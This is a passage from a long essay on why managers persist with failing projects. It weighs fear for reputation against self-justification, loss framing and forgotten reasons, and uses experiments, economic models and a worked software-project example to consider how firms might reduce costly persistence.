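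If surprise is part of the problem, the best time to reduce the penalty is before the change. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has published advice that people who may contradict themselves should describe the arguments that persuaded them, or present themselves from the start as people who change their minds when they hear good arguments. The manager could have told the board that she would review the market every six months and switch if a better product appeared. Switching would then have looked like keeping to the plan. But after that announcement the engineers might have worked fewer weekends, since they worked them partly because they believed that the department would use the system.

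### From strangers to colleagues

Almost everyone in these experiments judged a stranger from a few sentences they had read minutes earlier. Dorison and colleagues acknowledge that they used small sums of money and that reactions might differ between people who deal with each other repeatedly. The people who judge the manager have known her for years, which could make her loss of standing smaller or larger.

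The effect could be smaller because they know much more about her. Someone who has read about only one decision has to base their whole opinion on it. Suppose a director has seen the manager make twenty decisions and judges her by the average. If cancelling the system lowers her rating on one of them by 0.62 points, it lowers the average by about 0.03. A large, visible cancellation will count for more than one decision in twenty, but it would have to count for a great deal more to affect the director's opinion as much as it affected strangers' opinions.

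Fritz argues that studies of politicians leave out most of what people use to tell a sincere change of mind from a convenient one, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and behaviour over time. Fritz sets business leaders aside, but the argument seems stronger for people who work in the same building. Colleagues can also ask the manager questions, and one who saw her look for ways to save the system before she gave up on it has evidence that the participants in these experiments lacked.

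However, the experiments leave out the people with most reason to be angry, since nobody who read about the plane had worked on it. The engineers gave up their weekends, and the colleagues who argued for the system staked some of their own standing on it. They may feel resentment more than a low opinion of the manager's judgement, and a rating of a stranger's competence doesn't measure resentment. People at work may also care more about consistency, if Staw and Ross's practising managers are typical.

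The trust game comes closest to measuring lost cooperation. Observers sent 47 per cent instead of 60 to players who had stopped, about a fifth less. The manager assumed that her colleagues would withdraw all their help. If they reduced it in the same proportion as the observers and never restored it, she would lose about £20,600 instead of £95,000. The total social cost of switching would then fall from £165,000 to about £90,600, well below the £150,000 gain. Strangers risking a few cents are a poor guide to how engineers will use their weekends, so the calculation shows only how much the answer depends on whether people help less or stop helping altogether.

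The experiments provide even less evidence about how long a loss of standing lasts, which made the largest difference to her calculation, because they end when the participant closes the survey. Field studies in workplaces have found that employees distrust managers whose words and actions don't match, but an employee who already distrusts a manager may notice more mismatches, so distrust could be the cause as well as the result. Better evidence would come from following teams for several years after a cancellation and comparing them with similar teams whose projects continued.

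There is at least a reason to expect some impressions to persist. Fritz cites the organisational researchers Cha and Edmondson, who argue that people seldom check their suspicion that a leader is a hypocrite, because the leader has power over them. An engineer who thinks the manager never meant to use the system is unlikely to tell her so. If she doesn't raise the subject, the engineer may go on declining her requests for years because of a mistaken belief she could have corrected in one conversation.

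## Is fear for one's reputation what makes people persist?

Observers in experiments trust people less, and often think them less competent, for abandoning a project, but fear of this judgment may not be why people carry on. Similarly, many drivers who keep to the speed limit would drive at the same speed if there were no police.

Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations for why people persist. The oldest is self-justification, the idea that people carry on to prove to themselves that their first choice was right. Another is loss framing, in which people are more willing to take risks to escape a loss than to make a gain. People may also treat past spending as a sign that they had good reasons they have since forgotten. Or they may have absorbed other people's judgements so fully that they follow them even when alone.

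These explanations make different predictions about what happens to persistence when the situation changes.

| Explanation | Nobody can see the choice | Someone else made the first decision | Everyone can compare the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for reputation | Much weaker | Weaker, if the aim was to hide a mistake | Weaker, if the aim was to hide a mistake |
| Absorbed judgement | No change | Little change | Little change |
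| Self-justification | No change | Much weaker | Weaker, because excuses are harder to believe |
| Loss framing | No change | No change, if the loss still feels like one's own | No change |
| Forgotten reasons | No change | Stronger, because a newcomer knows least about the reasons | Disappears |

### Choosing in private

Dorison and colleagues tested the first of these changes in their third experiment. Participants read the same story as before but chose for themselves whether to finish the product. They then played the trust game as the player who decides how much to return. Some knew that the other player would see their choice about the product before deciding how much to send. The rest knew that the other player would never find out.

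The estimate from the first 803 recruits was imprecise because 42 per cent of them failed the comprehension questions. Dorison and colleagues therefore recruited 1,984 more, and analysed 1,589 of the 2,787 recruits. Adding people after looking at the data makes a false positive more likely, but the effect of being observed was not significant before or after the extra recruits were added.

The odds of finishing were 1.05 times as high in public as in private (95 per cent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). If, for illustration, 60 per cent of people finished in private, the interval would correspond to between 56 and 66 per cent finishing in public. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

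People who finished the product were in fact slightly more trustworthy, returning 35 per cent of the tripled money against 31 per cent for those who stopped. An observer who sent a dollar would have got back $1.05 on average from someone who finished and 93 cents from someone who stopped. The gap was about the same in public and in private, so finishing seems to go with being trustworthy and not just with wanting to look trustworthy.

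Dorison and colleagues suggest that their participants had already internalised how others would judge them. They cite a proposal by Jordan and Rand that people protect their reputation as a rule of thumb, even when nobody is watching. This is close to Doody's idea that people want to hide misfortune for its own sake. A 2016 study cited in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* gives it a little indirect support, finding that people who tend to follow social rules are more prone to the sunk-cost effect.

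A simpler explanation is that reputation has little to do with persistence. The experiment can't distinguish this from the idea that people absorb the habit of persisting from observers, because both predict that an audience makes no difference. Comparing people from places where observers judge quitting differently could help, since a habit absorbed from observers should vary with those judgments. The comparisons so far are hard to reconcile. One study found managers in South and East Asia more willing to honour sunk costs than North American ones, while another found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones.

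Participants may also have cared about their reputation without realising that stopping would damage it, a possibility Dorison and colleagues leave open. Or the few cents at stake may have been too little to worry about. In Fox and Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), the imagined stakes were higher. People who played an administrator committed most to a failing policy when their job was insecure and others had resisted the policy. People may care much more about an audience that can sack them than about an anonymous partner in an online game.

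### When someone else made the first decision

The best-known evidence on responsibility is Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Students imagined being a financial executive who had to give $10 million to either the consumer products or the industrial products division of a company. They then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between them. Other students made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first. Students gave far more to a failing division if they had picked it themselves.

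This fits self-justification, but it fits fear for reputation too, since someone who backed the wrong division has a mistake to hide. Staw also asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, which may have made them feel accountable.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), analysed the answers of 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, whether or not they had chosen it. Only 40 split the money evenly, so most were not answering carelessly. But Białek and colleagues did not ask participants to justify their choice, reasoning that explaining a choice also helps people remember it. If explaining the choice was what made Staw's students feel responsible, leaving out that step could account for the difference.

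FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an open-science group's replication database, lists that failure and one attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. The effect also appeared in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), an experiment run by the usual standards of economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the first investment themselves. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility contributed to escalation, but that escalation also occurred without it.

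A nine-year study of 132 Californian banks (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) also provides some evidence. After senior managers left, their banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. The managers who made the loans may have been slow to admit that the loans had gone bad. However, a bank may replace its managers because its loans are failing, and new managers have their own reason to write off loans quickly, while they can still blame their predecessors.

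*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) addresses part of this problem by studying cost changes that nobody chose. In some mergers, the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares. Suppose it promises ten million shares worth $50 each, and a rising stock market lifts them to $55 before the deal closes. The business then costs $550 million instead of $500 million, for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's judgement. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost shocks reduced the rate at which firms later sold the business by 8 to 9 per cent, which would mean selling about 18 in every 100 such businesses instead of 20. The effect was much smaller once the chief executive who led the acquisition had left.

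Self-justification fits this pattern better than fear for one's reputation does, and Guenzel interprets the pattern as a process within the person. A sensible board would not have blamed the chief executive's judgement for the extra $50 million, because everyone could see that the market had moved after the deal was binding. A wish to be known for finishing things doesn't easily explain the pattern either. In Umphres's experiments, observers rewarded people for carrying on with projects they had inherited, which suggests that a new chief executive would also have lost standing by selling. Reputation could still matter if directors compare the sale price with the total the firm paid, because the chief executive who made the deal would then have good reason to put off a sale that would show a large loss.

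Self-justification is a weaker explanation for the results in Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018), which reports eight experiments with 6,076 people about costs that someone else had incurred. In one scenario, people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake if another person had put time, effort and money into it. The eater has no earlier choice to justify. They might be eating out of politeness, which would be a concern about reputation, but the effect did not depend on whether the other person would see them persist, or on how close the two were.

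These choices were imagined, and people may be politer in imagination than in real life. Still, the results suggest a more general cause than pride or reputation. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a suggestion by Arkes and Ayton that adults apply the rule "Don't waste" too widely. That would explain the choices about the cake and also those about the TV dinners, which students imagined throwing away with nobody watching.

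### Adjusting one's values to fit the past

In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout turn self-justification, which can sound vague enough to explain anything, into a model that rules some things out. In their example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and on the day there is a snowstorm. Seeing the game is worth $180 to him, but he would pay $200 to avoid the drive. Compared with never having bought the ticket, he is $100 worse off if he stays at home and $120 worse off if he goes, so he should stay at home.

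Bob also wants to feel that he chose well, and he can change how much he thinks he values the game. If he persuades himself that it is worth $300, then buying the ticket and driving through the snow comes to 300 − 200 − 100 = 0. That is no worse than not buying the ticket, so he has nothing to regret. If he stays at home, he has paid $100 for nothing, however much he thinks the game is worth.

Let w be the weight Bob gives to avoiding regret, and 1 − w the weight he gives to what he really values. Staying at home costs him $100 on both counts, so its weighted cost is $100. Going costs him $120 in what he really values and nothing in regret, so its weighted cost is $120 × (1 − w). Going is better for him whenever w is more than one sixth.

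There are limits to what Bob can persuade himself of. If he had bought a financial option for $100 and would lose another $20 by exercising it in a snowstorm, he would let it expire, because nobody can believe that losing $120 is better than losing $100. He would also stay at home if the ticket was free and he had lost $100 on an unexpected utility bill, because he made no choice that needs defending. If he simply wanted to avoid waste, he would treat the basketball ticket and the financial option the same way.

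The manager is in a harder position than Bob. If she finishes the in-house system, she will have spent £900,000 on it, and she would have gained £250,000 by waiting for the rival product. To believe that she was right to start, she has to think the system is worth £1.15 million. She could hardly believe this when her own estimate is £400,000. It would be easier if the benefits were less definite, such as flexibility or independence from suppliers.

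People responsible for a failing choice seem to interpret the evidence in its favor. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found that such people were biased in how they evaluated information, though not in how they searched for it. The biased evaluation partly explained why they put more money in.

Eyster and colleagues also note that their equations apply just as well to an employee who can influence how a superior judges past performance. The adjusted values are then the arguments the superior would accept. Records of managers' decisions may therefore fit private self-justification and fear for reputation equally well. Telling these two motives apart requires changing who can see the choice, as Dorison and colleagues did.

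### Forgotten reasons

In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely model what happens when people forget why they started a project. Suppose a firm's projects are worth either £400,000 or £800,000, and it usually expects to spend £150,000 completing one. If starting costs £100,000, the firm starts either kind, but if starting costs £600,000, it starts only the more valuable kind. Later, completing a project turns out to cost £700,000, and nobody remembers the project's value. If the firm has spent £600,000, the project must be worth £800,000, so the firm should finish it. If the firm has spent £100,000, the project could be either kind. If both are equally likely, the average value is £600,000, so the firm should stop.

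With a perfect memory, the firm would compare the £700,000 with the project's value and ignore what it had spent. Baliga and Ely tested this with participants who decided first whether to start a project and later whether to complete it. When participants could see the project's value at both stages, they were less likely to complete projects that had cost more to start, as if they were adding the old cost to the new one. When they had to remember the value, they were roughly 20 to 30 per cent more likely to complete a project that had been expensive to start than a cheap one.

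This is some of the best evidence that people persist without concern for reputation, since the participants had no colleagues to impress. But the theory predicts the effect of responsibility badly. It implies that a new executive, who knows least about why a project began, should rely most on what the organisation has spent. Baliga and Ely give the example of Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and continued his predecessor's restructuring. They interpret this as relying on a plan when the original reasons had been lost. The banks and the acquiring firms, however, gave up more readily under new managers. Guenzel's cost shocks are also a problem for the theory, because they came after the decision to buy.

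### Trying to get back to zero

Loss framing comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further pound of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in thousands of pounds. A manager who still feels £600,000 down has a pain of 24.5. An even bet to win or lose £200,000 would leave her with a pain of 20 or 28.3, an average of 24.1, so she takes it. She would accept a chance of winning as low as 46 per cent. Someone who has lost nothing, and feels losses twice as strongly as gains, would need at least a two in three chance to take the same bet.

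If she accepts that the £600,000 is gone and measures her gains and losses from today, she becomes as cautious as anyone else. In one laboratory study that Eyster and colleagues cite, people took more risks after losses on paper and fewer after losses they had realised.

Loss framing cannot explain why the manager would finish the software system, because neither of her options is a gamble. Even counting from the beginning, she loses £500,000 if she finishes and £350,000 if she switches. Loss framing may explain why people keep drilling for oil or chasing a trading loss. But Negrini and colleagues found that the larger participants' first investment was, the less likely they were to continue investing, and they think loss aversion could explain that too. Since loss framing can predict either more or less persistence, it is little help in predicting a particular decision until one knows what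 starting point the person is counting from.

### Where reputation matters most

Fear for reputation explains persistence best when the decision maker knows something that observers don't. In Kanodia's model, a manager who switches reveals private information about how her first choice turned out. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, report experiments in which this difference in knowledge played a key role in when people escalated. The other explanations don't obviously predict this, because someone who wants to justify a choice to herself knows the facts whether or not her superiors do, and a loss is the same size either way. The experiments show that people respond to this difference when researchers create it, but not how many managers face it.

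Persistence seems to weaken but not disappear when the facts are public, as players' scoring records are. Staw and Hoang (1995) found that American professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft than those players' performance justified. Camerer and Weber (1999) checked whether the teams might have had sensible reasons and still found escalation, but it was smaller and shorter-lived than in Staw and Hoang's study.

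Some persistence also seems to be a mistake. *Mnemonomics* cites an experiment with lottery tickets in which the sunk-cost effect almost vanished once the researchers made it obvious that the cost was sunk. If people had been persisting to protect their reputation or pride, making this obvious should have had little effect.

Sleesman and colleagues' *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of research on escalation, could not show how much reputation matters, because few experiments had varied it. It concluded that researchers had concentrated on projects and psychology "at the expense of social and structural factors". The pooled results do suggest that escalation has several causes. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, these include protecting one's image, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and a lack of information or options.

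The later meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect faded with time for things people had bought but not for projects they were funding. Reputation might explain the difference, since other people usually remember who promised what in a project, but few know or care what someone paid for a theatre ticket. The greater need to justify a bigger decision could also explain it.

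Reputation therefore probably accounts for little of the persistence that psychologists usually measure, in which strangers make one imaginary choice. If 60 in every 100 people would finish in private, the top of the confidence interval in Dorison and colleagues' experiment implies that an audience would add only six more. Some of those 60 would have good reasons to finish, and others may be following a habit they once learned from other people's disapproval. If that habit counts as reputation, reputation's share could be much larger, but no experiment has yet measured it.

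Fear for one's reputation probably explains more persistence in organisations, among managers whose superiors know less than they do and control their careers. The manager of the software system fits that description until the board learns the price of the rival product. She may be right that she would lose the promotion by dropping the system. If so, that loss should count in her decision, even if she would have finished the system without that risk.

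## When a manager's reputation costs the organisation money

The manager calculated as if one person bore every cost and received every gain. In a firm, the costs and gains fall on different people, so a choice that is right for her can be wrong for everyone else.

Suppose her colleagues never help her again and the firm has to pay to replace their help. The firm gains £150,000 by buying the rival product, but loses help worth £95,000 and £10,000 worth of her time while she repairs relations, so it ends up £45,000 better off. Switching damages the manager's reputation, which costs her £60,000 in promotion prospects, but it also saves her the £20,000 risk of being exposed later, so her net loss is £40,000. Suppose also that her bonus gives her a tenth of the firm's gain.

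| Effect of switching | Firm | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the rival product | +£150,000 | |
| Lost help | −£95,000 | |
| Repairing rapport | −£10,000 | |
| Her reputation | | −£40,000 |
| Her bonus | −£4,500 | +£4,500 |
| Total | +£40,500 | −£35,500 |

She will therefore finish the in-house system. She has ignored the £600,000 and counted every future cost that falls on her, but the firm is still worse off. The two totals add up to the £5,000 margin in the single calculation, so the firm could pay her £35,500 to switch and come out £5,000 ahead. A bonus alone would persuade her only if it gave her about 89 per cent of the firm's gain.

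The result of the single calculation depended on how long her colleagues stay resentful, but that makes no difference here. If they forgive her after a year, the firm gains £122,400 from switching. Her tenth of that is £12,240, which still leaves her £27,760 worse off.

The £5,000 probably understates what people gain overall. If she misses the promotion, much of what she loses goes to the candidate who gets it. The engineers also get back the weekends they were giving up for her. An analyst who counts only the decision-maker's losses will miss both gains.

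### Why switching reveals slowness

Some observers make the sunk-cost mistake themselves and so penalise a manager for dropping a project. But she can lose standing even with observers who reason perfectly. Kanodia, working with Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut, built a model that shows how. They begin with a case much like the software system. A department manager buys production equipment, soon learns that other equipment could do the same work more cheaply, and refuses to switch to avoid wasting the investment. Earlier explanations of such refusals relied on psychology, and the three researchers wanted one in which everyone reasons correctly.

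In the model, a manager runs her own small business for one period and then looks for a job with a large firm. Nobody, including her, knows whether she is talented. Talent here means foresight, so a talented manager tends to find out sooner how things will turn out.

The manager has to choose between two projects, and only one of them suits the conditions. If she finds out early which one it is, she picks it. Otherwise she guesses, starts work and finds out partway through. If she guessed wrong, she can pay to switch or carry on with the wrong project. Employers later see which projects she worked on and whether the business did well, but not when she found out which project was right.

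A manager who found out early never needs to switch. Switching therefore shows that a manager found out late, and managers without talent find out late more often.

Suppose half of all managers are talented, and that 20 per cent of the talented and 60 per cent of the rest find out late. Out of 100 managers, 10 talented and 30 untalented managers find out late, so a quarter of the late group are talented. When a manager switches, her reputation, meaning how likely employers think she is to be talented, falls from 50 to 25 per cent. If half of the late group guess wrong and all of those managers switch, the managers who never switch have a reputation of 56 per cent.

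Suppose a talented manager will produce £200,000 for her new employer and an untalented one £50,000. The employer can't directly measure what she produces. It sees only whether her record in the job is good, which has a probability of 0.8 if she is talented and 0.5 if she isn't. In the model, competition pushes employers to pay her nothing for a bad record and enough for a good one that her average pay equals what they expect her to produce.

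A manager with a reputation of 25 per cent will produce £87,500 on average and has a 57.5 per cent chance of a good record, so employers offer her about £152,200 if her record is good. They offer a manager with a reputation of 56 per cent about £200,900 for the same record. A manager who discovers late knows that her chance of a good record is 57.5 per cent, whatever employers believe. She can expect £115,500 if she hides the late discovery and £87,500 if she reveals it, so hiding it is worth £28,000 to her.

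### Always, sometimes or never

She compares this loss in expected pay, which the model calls F, with J, the gain from switching. Suppose the right project succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the wrong one 30 per cent, and that success brings in £100,000 more than failure. Switching is then worth £50,000 before its cost. If it costs £20,000, J is £30,000, which is more than the F of £28,000, so she switches.

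The size of F depends on what other managers do. If nobody who guessed wrong ever switches, carrying on is no longer good evidence of foresight, because many of those who carry on found out late. Employers then learn a little from results, and her reputation is 54 per cent if the project succeeds and 42 per cent if it fails. Hiding the late discovery is worth only about £19,000 in this case. If J is lower than that, she does better by carrying on even when everyone else does.

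When J is between £19,000 and £28,000, managers who guessed wrong will neither all switch nor all carry on. Suppose J is £25,000. If they all switched, hiding would be worth £28,000, so each would prefer to carry on. If none switched, hiding would be worth £19,000, so each would prefer to switch. The only stable outcome is for them to switch about 77 per cent of the time, because hiding is then worth exactly £25,000.

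| Cost of switching | Gain from switching (J) | What managers who guessed wrong do |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £30,000 | Always switch |
| £25,000 | £25,000 | Switch about three times in four |
| £35,000 | £15,000 | Never switch |

In the bottom row, 20 of every 100 managers carry on with the wrong project, and each gives up £15,000. Managers as a group get nothing in return for this £300,000, because employers pay managers, on average, what they expect them to produce, and hiding information doesn't change that. Whatever a manager gains by hiding a late discovery comes at the expense of those who found out early, whose steady records now count for less. Each manager is right to carry on, given what the others are doing, but they would all expect to be better off if none could hide anything.

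The manager in the model owns the business and so receives the whole of J. A manager who received only a tenth of J would always switch if the gain were above about £280,000 and never switch if it were below about £190,000. Kanodia extends the argument to managers who stay in one firm, provided the firm can't commit to ignoring what a switch reveals.

If employers can see when the manager found out, her reputation falls to 25 per cent whether she switches or not. She then has no reason to persist, so she may as well switch and take the gain.

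The problem is also small when employers are already nearly sure whether she is talented. Hiding a late discovery is worth at most about £7,400 if they start out 95 per cent sure that she is, and about £5,300 if they start out 95 per cent sure that she isn't. The problem is smaller too in jobs where talent matters less. If a talented manager produced £100,000 instead of £200,000, the most she could gain by hiding a late discovery would fall from £28,000 to about £4,700.

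The model can also produce what looks like a sunk-cost effect. Suppose projects have several stages, with the same chances as before of missing the signs at each one. A manager has a reputation of 25 per cent if she switches after missing them once, 10 per cent after missing them twice, and below 4 per cent after three times. She has also spent more by then. An outsider would see that managers who had spent more were less willing to switch, although none of them cared about the money already spent.

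### New managers and old hands

Reputation can also make people change course too readily. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information, and later she becomes unwilling to act on new information.

Suppose everyone in an industry thinks a product deserves an investment of £500,000, but a new manager's research suggests £900,000. The more she trusts her research, the closer she will move to £900,000. Observers know this, so she can look well informed by investing more than her research justifies. A year later, better research suggests £400,000. She cuts too little, because a large cut would show that her first estimate was poor. Moving away from the industry's £500,000 did not carry this risk, because that estimate was not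 hers.

This doesn't quite match the result that a manager with an established reputation can safely switch. The two are consistent if the risk of switching depends on how much doubt remains about a manager's ability. Many decisions may not remove that doubt, particularly if the results took years to appear.

Whether a change of mind looks bad also depends on how observers expect talented people to behave. Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, modelled a consultant who gives a client an early opinion and then a final one, each based on private information. If talented consultants' information improves faster, those who change their minds may be more likely to be talented than those who don't. A mediocre consultant is tempted to gamble by repeating the first opinion, because being right twice brings the highest pay, though being wrong twice brings the lowest.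 Li expects people to value changes of mind most where mistakes do great damage, as in wars and major economic reforms.

The software manager's standing therefore depends on what the board thinks a better manager would have done. The rival product did not exist when she proposed the in-house system. If talented managers were no more likely than others to foresee it, switching is not evidence about her talent and should not change her reputation. The board can reason this way only if it knows when the product came out.

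### Penalties that rest on a mistake

The employers in the model judge managers correctly, since managers who switch are less likely to be talented. But in the hotel film experiments, people thought slightly less of someone for abandoning a film that had cost money, even though the payment was no evidence of whether the rest was worth watching. A director who thinks the manager is throwing away £600,000 by switching makes a similar mistake.

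The manager still has to take this director's opinion into account. If she loses the promotion because of it, she loses as much as she would if the director were right. A single calculation that left out unfair penalties would mislead her about the consequences she faces.

Counting the penalty as a cost doesn't settle whether she may base her decision on it. The firm pays her to look after its interests, and finishing the system would cost the firm £45,000 to protect her from a loss of £40,000. She could tell the board about the rival product and explain that recommending it puts her at a disadvantage. Many people would think she should, although it would be unreasonable to design an organisation that relied on managers doing so.

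The firm is in a different position because it can change what its directors and staff believe. An employer who turns down a good applicant because customers are prejudiced is also responding to a real future cost, but most people think this is wrong. Treating the prejudice as fixed helps preserve it. Similarly, if managers never change course for fear of what directors will think, the directors never see a well-judged change that might alter their views.

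If engineers refuse to help because they wrongly believe that finishing the system would recover the £600,000, their refusal still delays other projects. The firm has to count that delay too until it has corrected the mistake. But an hour spent explaining the figures might cost £2,000 and save part of the £95,000, so the firm should explain them before it compares finishing the system with switching.

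Correcting the directors' misunderstanding of sunk costs may not change the manager's choice. Suppose that misunderstanding accounts for £25,000 of her £40,000 loss, and reasonable doubts about her foresight account for the other £15,000. If the firm corrects the misunderstanding, she still loses £10,500 by switching, after counting her bonus.

The firm would find it harder to remove the reasonable doubts about a manager who switches, and it might not want to. A switch gives it accurate information about which managers to promote, at least when others could have seen the problem sooner. Kanodia also doubted that a firm could keep a promise to ignore this information for good, and knew of no firm with binding contracts that set the probability of promotion for each long history of decisions and results.

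### Sharing the information

Given the model, an obvious remedy is to let observers see what the manager sees. Berg and colleagues found in experiments that escalation depends on private information, and they point out that organisations can change who knows what through their design, as well as through explicit rewards. In the software example, the firm could have someone other than the manager collect prices for competing products every quarter and send them straight to the board.

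But partial information can make things worse. Halac and Kremer (2016), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, modelled a manager who learns about a project privately and cares what others think of it. In their main example, a banker learns that a loan is bad when the borrower fails to pay, and can hide this by lending more. Observers see only whether the banker carries on. The longer the project survives, the better they think it is, and the more reputation the banker would lose by ending it. In the model, the banker stops if bad news arrives before a certain date, but after that date carries on even when sure to lose money.

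That date comes sooner when people expect more of the project at the start. A perfectly accurate public report would solve the problem, because the banker would have nothing left to hide. A vague report can increase the waste, because a favourable one raises expectations and makes stopping harder. An unfavourable one makes stopping easier, but Halac and Kremer show that when the report is vague enough, the harm from favourable reports outweighs this benefit. This happens only where managers learn from bad news. Where they learn from breakthroughs, as in much research, a public report at the start always helps.

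With the software system, the manager has reason to give the board the rival's price instead of a general assurance that the project is on track. If that assurance later proved wrong, the expectations it raised would make stopping more embarrassing.

A manager may also avoid using information that reflects badly on her. *Endogenous Vindication* (2025) summarises a model by Chen and Schneemeier in which more precise disclosure attracts better-informed investors, whose trading gives a manager useful feedback. But she becomes more reluctant to follow that feedback when doing so would reveal that she was badly informed. The paper also cites Liu and Sanyal's finding that cancelling a project can prevent anyone from checking the advice behind it. If the firm drops the half-built system, nobody will know whether it would have worked, so the manager can't be proved right.

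### Judging the reasons

A firm could also protect managers whose decisions were sensible when they made them. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, consider how best to do this for an adviser who decides whether to recommend a risky project. Everyone can see who recommended a project that failed, but nobody sees what the organisation missed when the adviser doesn't recommend one. An adviser who shares all the organisation's goals but also wants to avoid looking incompetent will therefore recommend too few projects.

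The same asymmetry affects the software manager. If she recommends the rival product and it works badly, people will blame her, but if she says nothing, no one may notice that the firm could have gained £150,000.

Lukyanov and colleagues show that paying advisers after a failure is cheaper than paying them a bonus for success. Suppose the organisation wants advisers to recommend any project with at least a 60 per cent chance of success, and an adviser whose project has exactly that chance needs an extra £4,000 on average to recommend it. A payment of £10,000 after a failure would provide this, because the adviser has a 40 per cent chance of receiving it. A success bonus would have to be £6,667. The failure payment costs less overall because advisers with better projects are less likely to receive it, whereas they are more likely to receive a success bonus.

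Most recommended projects are more likely to succeed than the borderline one. If their average chance of success is 80 per cent, the organisation pays the £10,000 for one recommendation in five, which costs an average of £2,000 per recommendation. It would pay the success bonus for four in five, which would cost an average of about £5,333 per recommendation, and most of that money would go to advisers who would have spoken up anyway.

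A guarantee of continued employment, or a rule that appraisals record whether a decision was defensible at the time, would work in the same way as a cash payment. Because hindsight distorts judgement, the firm would have to write down what the manager knows when she makes the decision.

Lukyanov and colleagues also find that the organisation should never correct the problem completely. The last few projects it could persuade advisers to recommend are barely worth having, so it gains more by saving on the payments. The result assumes that advisers don't know their own ability. If they do, they can instead recommend too many risky projects to look confident.

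The model covers the decision to recommend a project but not a later decision about whether to continue it, so applying it to a switch is an extension. It also implies that a firm should not share everything while it is trying to encourage proposals. Rejecting bad proposals in private reviews then protects advisers better than rejecting them in public, because a public rejection damages an adviser's reputation as much as a failed launch. A firm can publish what competing products cost without publishing every proposal it has rejected.

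The organisation can also ask for fewer public commitments. Li compares asking a consultant for two opinions over time with asking for a single opinion at the end. A consultant who has given no early opinion has no reason to distort the final one. But the client loses the information in the early opinion, and can't recover it by asking for both at the end, because the consultant will give the final opinion twice. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* predicts a similar distortion even without an audience, with people who state an estimate before seeing new evidence responding too little to that evidence, compared with people who state one only afterwards.

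### Handing the review to someone new

Someone who did not choose a project could review it, since they would have no earlier choice to defend. Jin and Scherbina (*Inheriting Losers*, 2011) found that new mutual fund managers sold inherited shares that had performed badly at a higher rate than other shares, even after allowing for what continuing managers were doing with the same shares. The difference was greater for managers hired from outside. Continuing managers may have kept these shares because of sunk-cost bias or to protect their careers, and neither reason would apply to a new manager.

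Handing over the review doesn't protect the original manager's standing, so she still has a reason to hide bad news from the reviewer. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) tested whether the threat of being found out outweighs this reason, using a multinational bank's records of lending to small and medium-sized businesses in Argentina.

Each loan officer looked after several firms and rated the risk of lending to each one every month. Under a bank rule, another officer usually took over a firm after three years. During the first two years, the ratings became too optimistic compared with those of other banks lending to the same firms. In the third year, as the handover approached, officers began to report the bad news. At the end of the second year, after allowing for other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 on the bank's five-point scale defaulted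 no more often than firms rated 1, the safest. At the end of the third year, they defaulted 28 percentage points more often.

The effects on officers' careers may explain this. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 per cent fewer firms. But if a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the previous officer's career was two to four times as great. New officers suffered no penalty for reporting bad news in their first six months.

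The rule determined when most handovers happened, so the pattern is unlikely to reflect the firms' own troubles. The bank's computer-generated ratings did not change in the same way, and officers became more candid even when no handover followed. The oldest quarter of officers, who probably had the most settled reputations, did not change their ratings as a handover approached. This fits the prediction that people whose ability is no longer in doubt have less to hide.

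New reviewers have reputations to build, and in Prendergast and Stole's model this leads newcomers to make changes that are too large. The bank seems to have avoided this, since new officers rarely downgraded firms and their ratings predicted defaults about as well as those of the officers they replaced. But Hertzberg and colleagues assume that officers needed verifiable grounds for a downgrade, so a reviewer who could cancel a software project on a hunch might behave differently. Someone who inherits a project may still be reluctant to stop it, because observers reward people for finishing what others began.

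*Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models people who delay abandoning projects to protect their reputations. When a shock forces some of them to stop through no fault of their own, others take the chance to stop too. People who expect such a shock have another reason to wait, so failing projects pile up. By the same reasoning, an annual review that cancels several projects at once would make losing one less embarrassing, but managers might keep bad projects going until the review. More frequent reviews would shorten the wait.

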